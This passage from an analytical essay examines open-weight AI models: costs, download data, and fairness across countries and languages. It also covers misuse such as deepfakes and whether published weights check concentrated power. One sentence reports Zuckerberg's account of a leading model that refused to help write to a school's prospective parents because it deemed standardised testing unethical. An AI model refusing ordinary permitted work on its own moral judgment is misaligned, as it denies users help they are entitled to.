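| Privacy | Data can stay on site | Host handles the data | Developer handles the data and may train on them |
| Skill needed | Installing, tuning and repairing a server | Ordinary programming | Ordinary programming |
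| Risk of being cut off | Low, apart from breakdowns | Moderate, but other hosts may have the model | Higher, unless hosts offer it too |

A hospital that must keep patient records on site has to own or at least control the hardware. If the records may leave the building, a contract can limit how long a host keeps them and who sees them, though the hospital has to trust the host to comply. Customers can also rent whole servers by the hour from companies like Vast.ai and load the weights themselves. They avoid buying hardware and get more control over the software, but they still need someone who can run it.

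Published weights make it easier to change suppliers. Business Today lists seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open through an API at launch, including Together AI, Nebius and Modal, as well as the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them drops the model or raises its price, a customer can move to another and keep the same model. A customer who leaves the supplier of a closed model usually has to change models too, and then retest everything built on the old one. Meta and Moonshot require larger hosts to sign an agreement, so customers still have fewer hosts to choose from than they would under an MIT licence.

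Hosted access can also fail when demand is too high. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, reports that demand surged within 48 hours of the model's launch and put pressure on Moonshot. People who run a model on their own machines don't compete with other users for capacity, but they can't add more quickly either.

### What access costs

The table compares prices for a customer that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back. The prices exclude taxes and discounts for repeated text.

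| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens sent / returned | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | $1.25 / $4.25 | $2,100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 / $10 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $6,000 |
| Comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models, July 2026 | Closed | About $5 / $17 | About $8,400 |

The last row is only an inference from Zuckerberg's statement that Meta charged roughly a quarter of what those two companies did. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25 in late 2025, which would make the bill $10,000, so his estimate is at least in the right range. But OpenAI cut its prices in October, so the difference may have narrowed.

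On these figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about half as much as a leading closed model. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, costs even less, so downloadable models aren't always the cheapest to rent. The price per token can also be misleading, because a model that costs half as much per token saves nothing if it needs twice as many tokens to do the job.

Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reports that Moonshot charges twice as much for a faster version of K3.1 Pro, which the company claims writes two to three times as quickly.

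### When owning becomes cheaper than renting

The monthly volume at which owning and renting cost the same is

break-even volume = monthly cost of owning ÷ rental price per token

Suppose a company buys four Mac Studios for $38,000 to run Muse Spark Open and uses them for three years. The purchase comes to about $1,060 a month. If each machine draws 250 watts continuously and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $110, for a total of about $1,170 a month. Meta's price for Muse Spark 1.1 averages $1.75 per million tokens when a user sends five tokens for every one returned. If hosts charge about the same for Muse Spark Open, the company would break even with renting at about 670 million tokens a month.

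The Macs probably couldn't reach that volume. They would have to generate about 42 tokens a second day and night while also processing more than 200 input tokens a second, and the estimate above was 7 to 10 generated at 8 bits for one user. Serving several people at once would raise the total, but few offices would keep the machines busy overnight. At these prices, privacy and independence are better reasons to buy them. The Macs compare better with a closed model at the higher prices in the table, because the break-even falls to about 170 million tokens, or 11 generated each second, but the company would be switching to a weaker model.

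A server for Kimi K3.1 Pro might cost $500,000 and last three years, which comes to $13,900 a month. Power and cooling might add $2,000 and part of an engineer's time $10,000, for a total of about $26,000. Moonshot's price averages $3.33 per million tokens, so a company would have to use about 7.8 billion tokens a month before running its own server cost less than paying Moonshot. If it already has an engineer with time to spare, the threshold drops to about 4.8 billion.

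The customer in the price table uses 1.2 billion tokens, so it would pay $4,000 to rent the model and $26,000 to run it itself. To break even, a company would need its server to generate an average of about 500 tokens a second around the clock, which is possible only if the server handles many requests at once.

Hosts and developers have customers at all hours, so their machines stand idle less. They can also reuse work when many prompts begin with the same text. Moonshot reports that its own service can do this for more than 90 per cent of the input in coding work, but Pipeshift warns that a new installation will start with different traffic and can't assume the same savings. (Pipeshift has an interest in this advice, since it sells help with running models.)

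Prices can also fall after a buyer has purchased a server. In July, when Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for K3, the server would have broken even at 5.2 billion tokens. Within three months, renting K3.1 Pro cost a third less, which raised the break-even point by half, even though the buyer could run the new model on the same server.

### Which models people download

Most downloads are of models small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1 per cent. In 2026, models with more than 70 billion parameters made up only 3 per cent of downloads.

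theCUBE Research credits its data only to recent studies, but the figures evidently come from the report on open models that Hugging Face published on 14 August 2026. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) attributes the 83 per cent to that report. Constellation Research quotes its count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, which theCUBE Research gives as more than 151,000. The percentages cover only models whose publishers declare a parameter count. An earlier analysis, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, found an even higher share of 92 per cent below one billion parameters among the 50 largest publishers.

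Many of these small models don't generate text. One of the most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search system can find sentences with a similar meaning. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, although it is several years old. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026.

Small models also lead in downloads among models that write text. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that five Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, had more downloads in one December than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

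But download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A company's automated tests might download a small model 1,000 times a day, which would add 30,000 downloads a month, while a hosting company might download Kimi K3 once and serve 100,000 customers with it. Most people who use the biggest models never download them, so they hardly appear in these counts.

Repeat downloads can greatly inflate the totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted 1.7 billion unique downloads for all of Hugging Face since it began hosting models, barely more than the raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in seven months. Companies' own totals are also open to doubt. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), whereas theCUBE Research gives about 2 billion for the first seven months of the year. Alibaba may have included other download sites.

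According to TraeAI's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), Hugging Face promoted its report by saying that small models still dominate real-world usage. The download counts support this for software that people install and run themselves. To compare all use, researchers would also need to know how heavily the models are used on hosting companies' machines. *The ATOM Report* (2026) therefore covers shares of hosted inference as well as downloads.

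### What fits on a consumer machine

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch's figures for this lag as six months on the Artificial Analysis index, seven on each of two sets of exam-style questions, and twelve on LMArena.

For example, Alibaba released a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025 that scored 53 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. About a week after the Qwen release, GPT-5 scored 69. The owner of a gaming card could therefore run a model that matched an older leader but was 16 points behind the newest one.

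Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The estimate is more than a year old, and none of the ten studies listed first in Epoch's *Data Insights* in mid-November 2026 updates it.

The models that fit on such a card have kept improving. Muse Glimmer, released a year after Epoch's estimate, can read images and use tools, and its developers intended it to work as an agent on a personal computer. According to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026), it also runs on Apple's own chips. The compressed version is 18 GB, so it needs a Mac with at least 24 GB of memory, which is more than many people have.

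An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can run it. The best model of that size in Epoch's data, which DeepSeek released in May 2025, scored 42. That is about the same as o1-mini, a small model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The leading model at the time of DeepSeek's release, o3, scored 67.

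## Whether open release spreads the benefits fairly

Some open-weight models run on a gaming graphics card or a laptop, so people who could never run Kimi K3.1 Pro can use them. Whether this makes open release fair depends on the standard of fairness, and people who argue about it often have different standards in mind.

### Three standards of fairness

Equal permission is the easiest standard to meet, because it requires only that everyone may use the model on the same terms, as under the MIT licence. The hosting clauses for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open fall slightly short of it, but they burden only companies that can afford a lawyer.

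The second standard is that people are equally able to use the models in practice. A student whose phone can't hold a 1.4-terabyte model file has the same permission to use the model that a bank has, but can't run it. The economist Amartya Sen illustrated this distinction with a bicycle, which gives transport to most people but not to someone whose disability prevents them from riding it.

The third standard is a fair share of the gains, such as money saved or patients treated. People disagree about what share is fair. Suppose a release is worth $10 a year to the student and $1 million to a company. Both are better off, but the gap between them has grown. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed judging inequalities by how well the worst-off group does compared with other possible arrangements. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, but it is useful here too. Open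 release passes this test only if the student does at least as well as she would under a realistic alternative, such as a free chatbot.

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish between democratising the use, development, profits and governance of AI. A company can spread use widely through a free app while keeping development and profits to itself. Benefits can also spread without open access, for example if a government taxes a closed developer's profits to fund public services. Of the three standards, permission and ability apply to use and development, and the third applies to profits. Governance concerns who makes the decisions.

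*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that research papers often use "democratization" to mean only access. This makes it easy to present a free model download as if it also shared the profits.

### Four people and one download

| | Permission | Real ability | Gains more from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a phone | Full | A very small model, or someone else's app | A free chatbot |
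| Clinic with poor internet | Full | A small model on a laptop | Open weights, if the connection often fails |
| Developer in a language with little training data | Full, up to any hosting limit | Small and medium models, which they can retrain | Open weights |
| Well-funded company | Full, except for selling access | Any model | Whichever suits each job |

The student could run a model with one billion parameters, which takes about half a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. A free chatbot gives her a far more capable model, as long as she has an internet connection and doesn't exceed the message limit. She may benefit from open weights indirectly, if a school or a start-up builds a free app on them.

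The best evidence that AI helps clinics comes from a study of a closed model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the assistant. OpenAI staff took part in the research. The assistant needed a connection to OpenAI's servers, so a clinic that loses its internet every afternoon would lose the assistant too.

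An open-weight model on the clinic's laptop would keep working. Google's MedGemma family of medical models, released in 2025, includes a 4-billion-parameter model that takes up about 2 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter. But it may not reduce errors as much as the much larger GPT-4o did, and Google tells developers to validate it before they use it with patients.

Developers who work in less common languages have the most to gain from open weights. Designers choose a model's tokens to suit the text they have, so words in these languages break into many small pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a job that costs $1,000 in English through an API that charges by the token costs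 $3,000 in that language, and the answer takes about three times as long to arrive. A developer with only API access can't change this, but one who has the weights can add whole words from their language to the vocabulary and train the model to use them.

The well-funded company can use a closed model for its hardest work, a hosted open model for routine jobs and its own server for confidential records. Its engineers can find out which is best for each. Equal permission to use open models helps this company more than the other three because it has everything else it needs.

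### AI use by country

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool in June 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. People in the South used AI more for learning and gaining new skills, while those in the North mostly used it to find information and recommendations.

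The table puts these figures beside those in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |

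Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed because use has grown by a similar proportion in both. The divide didn't narrow on either measure during a period with many open releases. It might have grown faster without them, but Microsoft's figures can't show this because they don't separate open models from closed ones.

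Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that the estimates start from anonymous data on the company's own users in 147 economies and are then adjusted for the devices people have. They may therefore be inaccurate for countries where few people use Microsoft's software, and they probably miss people who run downloaded models offline. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

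Much of the divide has causes that no licence can change. About a third of people in the Global South don't use the internet, compared with a tenth in the North, and 11 per cent have no electricity. Fewer than half have basic digital skills, compared with 70 per cent in the North. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Open weights can help someone with a laptop and an unreliable connection, but somebody still has to download the model and know how to install it.

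A country's success in building AI also doesn't guarantee that its people use it. The United States ranked 21st by share of people using AI in the first quarter of 2026, at 31.3 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1 per cent. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that use varies within the United States as well. A national average therefore may not show whether the people who most need access have it.

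### Where the computing capacity is

A country that wants to run large open models for its own clinics and companies needs processors as well as weights. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in June 2026 that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation.

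An earlier census by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford covers more countries. They counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) across nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the regions, in 33 countries, had processors suited to AI. The United States, China and the European Union accounted for 75 of those. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

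Of the 33 countries, 24 had the kind of processors needed to train models, while the other nine had only the kind suited to inference. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) had called the first group Compute North, the second Compute South, and countries with no AI processors in the public cloud Compute Deserts.

A developer in a Compute Desert can download Muse Spark Open legally and for free, but may find that the nearest machine able to run it is in another country and belongs to a foreign company. Their users' data would then go abroad, much as it would with a closed service. The census leaves out smaller local providers and machines owned by universities and companies, so some of these countries have more capacity than it counts. The shortage matters much less for models small enough to run on a laptop.

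Many governments are paying to depend less on foreign AI companies. But Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the products Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others sell for this purpose often only change the form of that dependence. A country might own the data center building and the model weights but still need an American company for chips and repairs.

### Performance across languages

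By 2026, leading models did almost as well in some other languages as in English. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* reports that on MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages, the gap with English fell from about 10 points in 2024 to less than one. The languages include Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, but all 14 have tens of millions of speakers, and people speak about 7,000 languages worldwide.

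Closed models produced some of this progress. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. South Korea then had one of the world's fastest increases in AI use, although government policy and a craze for AI-made cartoon portraits also contributed. OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve its models' Korean, since South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other country except the United States.

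Speakers of a small language in a poor country can't offer a company that incentive. Microsoft's data show less use of AI, even after adjusting for income and internet access, in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training data.

Open weights let other groups adapt a model themselves. In October 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan nonprofit, released Sunflower, a pair of language models for Uganda's many languages. It built them by further training the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. Sunbird didn't need Alibaba's approval or the money to train a model from scratch. In Sunbird's own tests, the Sunflower models understood most Ugandan languages better than any other model. The smaller one takes about 7 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it could run on a good laptop.

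AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained its first models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023. It later switched to adapting open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which it decided was better than training its own.

Without such work, open models can be the worse choice for these languages. David Adelani and colleagues tested models in 17 African languages for *IrokoBench* (2024), and the best open-weight model scored about 60 per cent as well as GPT-4o. Those models are now old, but the result shows why releasing weights isn't enough. Somebody also has to collect text, check translations and pay for the training, which nobody has done for most languages.

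Developers also work with limited information about the models they adapt. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, report that models whose publishers disclosed something meaningful about the training data made up most downloads in 2022 but less than 40 per cent by 2025. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether a model is bad at their language because the training data included very little text in it or because that text was poor, and the two problems need different remedies.

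### Where closed services are unavailable or too expensive

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Hardly anyone used it in Israel and South Korea, where other services already met people's needs.

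Microsoft attributes this partly to DeepSeek's open licence. But most of these people were presumably using DeepSeek's own chatbot, which is free and requires no credit card. Huawei and other Chinese companies also promoted it in Africa through telecom services. A free Chinese chatbot with secret weights might have spread almost as far, so these figures are better evidence for free services without national restrictions than for open weights.

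The weights matter more if the free service stops. If DeepSeek began charging, or a government blocked its app, a company in Minsk or Nairobi could offer the same model from its own machines. The weights therefore work like insurance for people in these countries. They are valuable even in years when people don't need them, but only if somebody nearby has the machines to run the model.

### Free services and public provision

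ChatGPT had an estimated 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Microsoft's figures imply a lower total for all AI tools together, about one billion people, or 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population. The gap is partly because ChatGPT's total includes older users and counts people with two accounts twice. On either figure, free closed services have given far more people access to a capable model than downloads have.

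They do this mainly for people like the student, who need no equipment or technical skill. Companies sometimes go further to win customers. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began giving people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan.

However, a free service gives its users no lasting right to it. OpenAI can lower the message limit, move free users to a weaker model or leave a country. In February 2026 it began showing adverts to free users in the United States. It can do this partly because few of those users have a better alternative. Open weights improve their position even if they never download a model, because a rival can always use the weights to build a competing service.

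Zuckerberg's plan for fairness also relies mostly on services. Besides promising everyone free or affordable access, he plans a "dynamic auction mechanism" that, according to Axios, will get paying users the computing power they need at the lowest possible price. An auction can lower prices when machines would otherwise be idle, which would suit a student who can wait until night. But when computing power is scarce, it goes to the highest bidder, and a company will usually outbid a clinic.

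Governments can provide computing power instead. India's national AI programme has about 38,000 processors, which start-ups and researchers can rent at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour each. At that price, a start-up would pay roughly $4,000 a month for eight 80 GB processors, which could hold Muse Spark Open at 4 bits per parameter. Observer Research Foundation's *Democratising AI* describes how India used its 2026 AI summit to promote equitable access to such resources across the Global South.

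The start-up could not run Claude or GPT-6 Astra on those machines, because it doesn't have the weights. Public computing power is much more useful with open release, and open release does more for the start-up once somebody has paid for the machines, so the two complement each other. But a programme like India's has a limited budget and helps only the people it admits.

A government can also pay for the model itself. In 2023, Seger and colleagues found only one publicly funded example, BLOOM. An international group of researchers had trained it on a French state supercomputer in 2022, with 176 billion parameters and coverage of 46 languages. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the training code and a full account of the data, which covered more than 1,000 languages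 and was about 40 per cent non-English.

A developer working in a poorly supported language can look up what Apertus was trained on, which they can't do with Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3. But Apertus wasn't a frontier model even when it came out. Taxpayers are unlikely to match what the largest companies spend on a single model, so a publicly funded model suits languages the market neglects better than it suits a company that wants the strongest coding agent.

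On Rawls's test, open release alone is worse for the student than a free closed service. The clinic does best with both. For the developer, neither a free chatbot nor public computing power can replace weights they are allowed to change, but the developer is better educated and better equipped than most people in their country. Whether the poorest speakers of the language benefit depends on what the developer builds and how much it costs them to use.

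### Who keeps the savings

The largest published estimate of what open models could save is $24.8 billion for 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, based it on five months of data from the model marketplace OpenRouter. There, open models processed about 21 per cent of the tokens but earned 4 per cent of the revenue, because they cost about one-sixth as much as closed models. Their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions were about 90 per cent of those of closed models.

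Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were paying for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. They calculated that switching all of them would have saved between 57 and 80 per cent of the spending on OpenRouter. Applying these percentages to estimates of the whole market, they put the potential savings between about $20 billion (57 per cent of $35.1 billion) and about $48 billion (80 per cent of $60.4 billion).

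Customers already save money, but much less than they could. Nagle and Yue estimated that people using open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones, which is at most 5 per cent of the potential saving.

The larger figure is probably too high. OpenRouter handles under 1 per cent of the market, and the calculation compares only prices and test scores. A customer may reasonably pay more for a service that is more reliable or that its lawyers have already approved. Some of the tests were public, and open models have since looked weaker on private ones. If that many customers had left, closed developers would also have cut their prices, so the last customers to switch would have saved less. Nagle and Yue point out one bias in the other direction, since they leave out the value of adapting a model, as Sunbird did.

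Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presented an earlier Meta-commissioned report on the benefits of open models. Independent researchers should repeat the calculation, although these ties don't make it wrong.

The discount has also shrunk for people who want the strongest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about half as much as a leading closed model, not one-sixth as much. Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices of open models to competition, since 16 hosting providers offered DeepSeek's V3 while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. The hosting clauses in newer licences may limit that competition.

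Most of the direct savings go to businesses. Nagle and Yue call buyers "consumers" but note that many are companies, and they exclude chatbots. Suppose a firm with a tutoring app spends $12,000 a month on a closed model and switches to an open one that costs $2,000. If five rivals can make the same change, competition will probably force the firm to pass on much of the $10,000 through lower subscriptions, but if it has the only tutoring app in its language, it can keep the money. Neither outcome saves money for a student who already uses a free chatbot.

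Consumers have gained a great deal from chatbots in other ways. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated their benefit to Americans at $97 billion in 2024, by asking people how much money they would want for giving up the tools for a month. That is about four times what Nagle and Yue think the whole world could save by switching to open models, though it isn't directly comparable with a saving on a bill. The most popular chatbots in 2024 ran on closed models.

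Developers of open models may also want to recover some of the savings later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half the costs, so they conclude that longer-term considerations must explain most of the openness they observed. If a developer plans to attract users now and charge them for a later model, today's discount is partly an introductory offer. But users keep the weights they have downloaded, which limits how much the developer can charge them for an upgrade.

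### Who bears the costs of misuse

Seger (Carnegie Council, 2024) lists a just distribution of AI's "benefits and burdens" among the aims of democratic governance. The burdens matter because an open model often harms people other than those who wanted it.

Fake intimate images are the best-documented case. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models, each adapted to imitate a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Ninety-six per cent of the models imitated women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many makers signalled that their models were for sexual images. Someone with a good graphics card could make such a model from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes.

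These image generators, mostly built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, show how unevenly the harm from open release can fall, though they don't show how people would misuse a frontier language model. Fine-tuning helps a developer serve speakers of a neglected language, but it also lets someone make fake images of a neighbour, who gets nothing from the release.

Closed services can cause the same harm on a larger scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, after people on X began asking it to undress women in photographs. Governments objected, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks. In May 2025 the largest site for adapted image models also banned models that imitate real people, though users kept the copies they already had.

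A release can do more good than harm overall and still distribute the harm unfairly. If a million users each gain $10 and a thousand victims each suffer harm worth $5,000, the benefits exceed the harm by $5 million, but the victims get none of that surplus unless somebody compensates them. They can rarely sue successfully, because the person who made a harmful image is often anonymous and no company has a log of the request. A victim who never accepted the MIT licence isn't bound by its disclaimer of the developer's liability, but she would still have to show which model produced the image and persuade a court that its developer was responsible for what a stranger did with it.

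The harm from hacking is distributed in a similar way, and poorer victims are less able to defend themselves. With open release, the clinic with poor internet could gain a useful assistant but lose its patient records to someone using another downloaded model. The companies that save the most by using open models could pay for some of the clinic's protection, for example through a fund that maintains software for clinics and schools. No licence on the large models of 2026 is known to require such payments.

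## Whether open release reduces concentrated control

Open release reduces a developer's control over the models it has already released, but not over the ones it builds next. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does later. But the developer still owns the computers that will train its next model, and it alone decides who gets access to that model.

### Control over the market, behaviour and politics

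A company controls the market if it can raise prices or change its terms without losing many customers. It controls a model's behaviour if it decides which requests the model refuses and what it says by default. Political control is the use of AI to govern, police or fight other people. A company can have one kind of control without the others. For example, it could sell its model cheaply against strong competition and still decide which requests the model refuses from a hundred million users.

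| Control over | What published weights change | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| The market | Customers can change hosts or run the model themselves | Few companies can afford to train the next model |
| Behaviour | Whoever runs the model can retrain it | People who use an app get its operator's choices |
| Politics and war | Outsiders can study and use a similar model | Armies, police, state data and secret models |

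Publishing a model's weights changes control over its behaviour more than other kinds of control. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, published R1 1776, a version it had retrained, without needing DeepSeek's permission, to answer questions about those subjects. Users of a closed model who dislike a refusal can only complain or stop using it. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg describes a leading model that refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

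Open release gives whoever runs a model the power to change its behaviour, but most people don't run their own. Someone who uses DeepSeek's model through Perplexity's app gets Perplexity's choices instead of DeepSeek's. Users can still choose among more operators, and those operators can differ in ways that a single closed developer would not allow.

### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people raise. His essay gives the fullest case for wide distribution as a check on power, and it has four steps:

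1. People's values conflict, so no single AI system could be good for everybody.
2. A person, company or government that alone had superintelligence would overpower everyone else.
3. If many people and institutions have it, they will check one another, as they do in a market or a democracy.
4. The safest course is therefore to distribute it widely.

The first two steps are plausible, and people who want AI development to slow down often accept them. The argument depends mainly on the third, which Zuckerberg supports with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. He argues that if only one person had such a lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

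PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, points out that he skips the case in between, where everybody has access but some have much more computing power. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord who spends ten times as much on the lawsuit, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The tenant's chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If only the landlord has a legal AI that makes his spending ten times as effective, her chance falls to 1 in 101. If both have it, her chance returns to about 9 per cent.

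In this example, wide access prevents a new imbalance but leaves the old one unchanged. The courts would become fairer than they are today only if extra computing power stopped helping at some point. That may well happen in a tenancy dispute, which has a limited number of good arguments. It is less likely in a search for software flaws, where someone who can run 10,000 copies of a model will keep finding flaws that someone with ten copies misses. Whoever has the most computing power can therefore gain the most from a model that everyone shares. Defenders of release can fairly reply that the same company would have an even bigger advantage if it also had the model to itself.

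Several powerful rivals also won't necessarily restrain each other. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compares advanced AI to the dragons in a television series. One family enforces a brutal peace while it has a monopoly on dragons, but when the family splits, both sides use them and ruin the country. He also objects that Zuckerberg has no answer to a harm that society can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Checks and balances usually let people respond to a wrong after it happens, so they work badly if the first wrong is a catastrophe.

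Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. A developer with 5 per cent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 500 units of computing power against everyone else's 95, or 84 per cent of the total. Publishing an earlier model's weights would not reduce that share. Zuckerberg offers two responses, both of which depend on who owns the data centres. He suggests that several developers might reach this stage at about the same time, and he wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive while devoting most of it to what individuals want.

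He also argues for delivering AI to everyone, which a company can do without publishing weights. A free Meta agent may help someone stand up to a landlord or an employer, but it does not enable them to check Meta's power. The scenario he calls most dangerous is one in which a developer trains powerful models and keeps them for its own use. Selling access to a closed model would avoid that scenario just as effectively as releasing the weights. But only published weights let people keep using a model after its developer turns against them.

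### Competition and the freedom to leave

The July letter that Microsoft published makes the more modest economic case that open weights bring competition among suppliers and protect customers from being locked into one.

PPC Land counted 77 companies behind the letter in late July, and the list has since grown to about 270 names. Most of the signatories sell something that people need more of when models are cheap:

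- Nvidia, AMD and Intel make processors, and Dell and Lenovo build servers.
- Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out computers.
- Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open-weight models.
- Uber, Zoom and Spotify put AI into their own products.

Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also signed, along with a few nonprofits, including Mozilla and EleutherAI. The companies' own interests help explain why the signatories ask for competition among model developers and say much less about how few companies make advanced chips. Those interests don't make their argument wrong, and customers also want cheap models.

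Competition can restrain a supplier even if hardly anyone leaves it. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished between customers who leave a declining organisation and those who complain to it. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. The most a closed developer can charge a customer who has an open alternative is roughly

highest price = value of the closed model − (value of the open model − cost of running it) + cost of switching

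Suppose a closed model is worth $10,000 a month to a company. An open model is worth $7,000 a month but costs $2,000 to run, and switching to it would cost the equivalent of $500 a month. The open model's net value to the company is therefore $4,500 a month, so the closed developer can charge at most $5,500 without giving the company a reason to switch. With no alternative, the developer could charge almost $10,000. The open model thus saves the company up to $4,500 a month even if the company never uses it.

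The restraint weakens quickly as the open model falls behind. If the open model were worth only $3,000 to the company, the closed developer could charge $9,500. Market control therefore depends heavily on how far open models lag behind the strongest ones, particularly on the hard tasks where they lag most.

Competition between closed developers also limits the control each one has, and in 2026 customers could choose between several strong ones. Open weights give customers a fallback that remains available if those developers merge or adopt similar terms.

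### What weights leave with the developer

The best-known case against treating openness as a remedy for concentrated control is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They grant that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend AI. But they argue that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry, because making and deploying large models also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they describe these as costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

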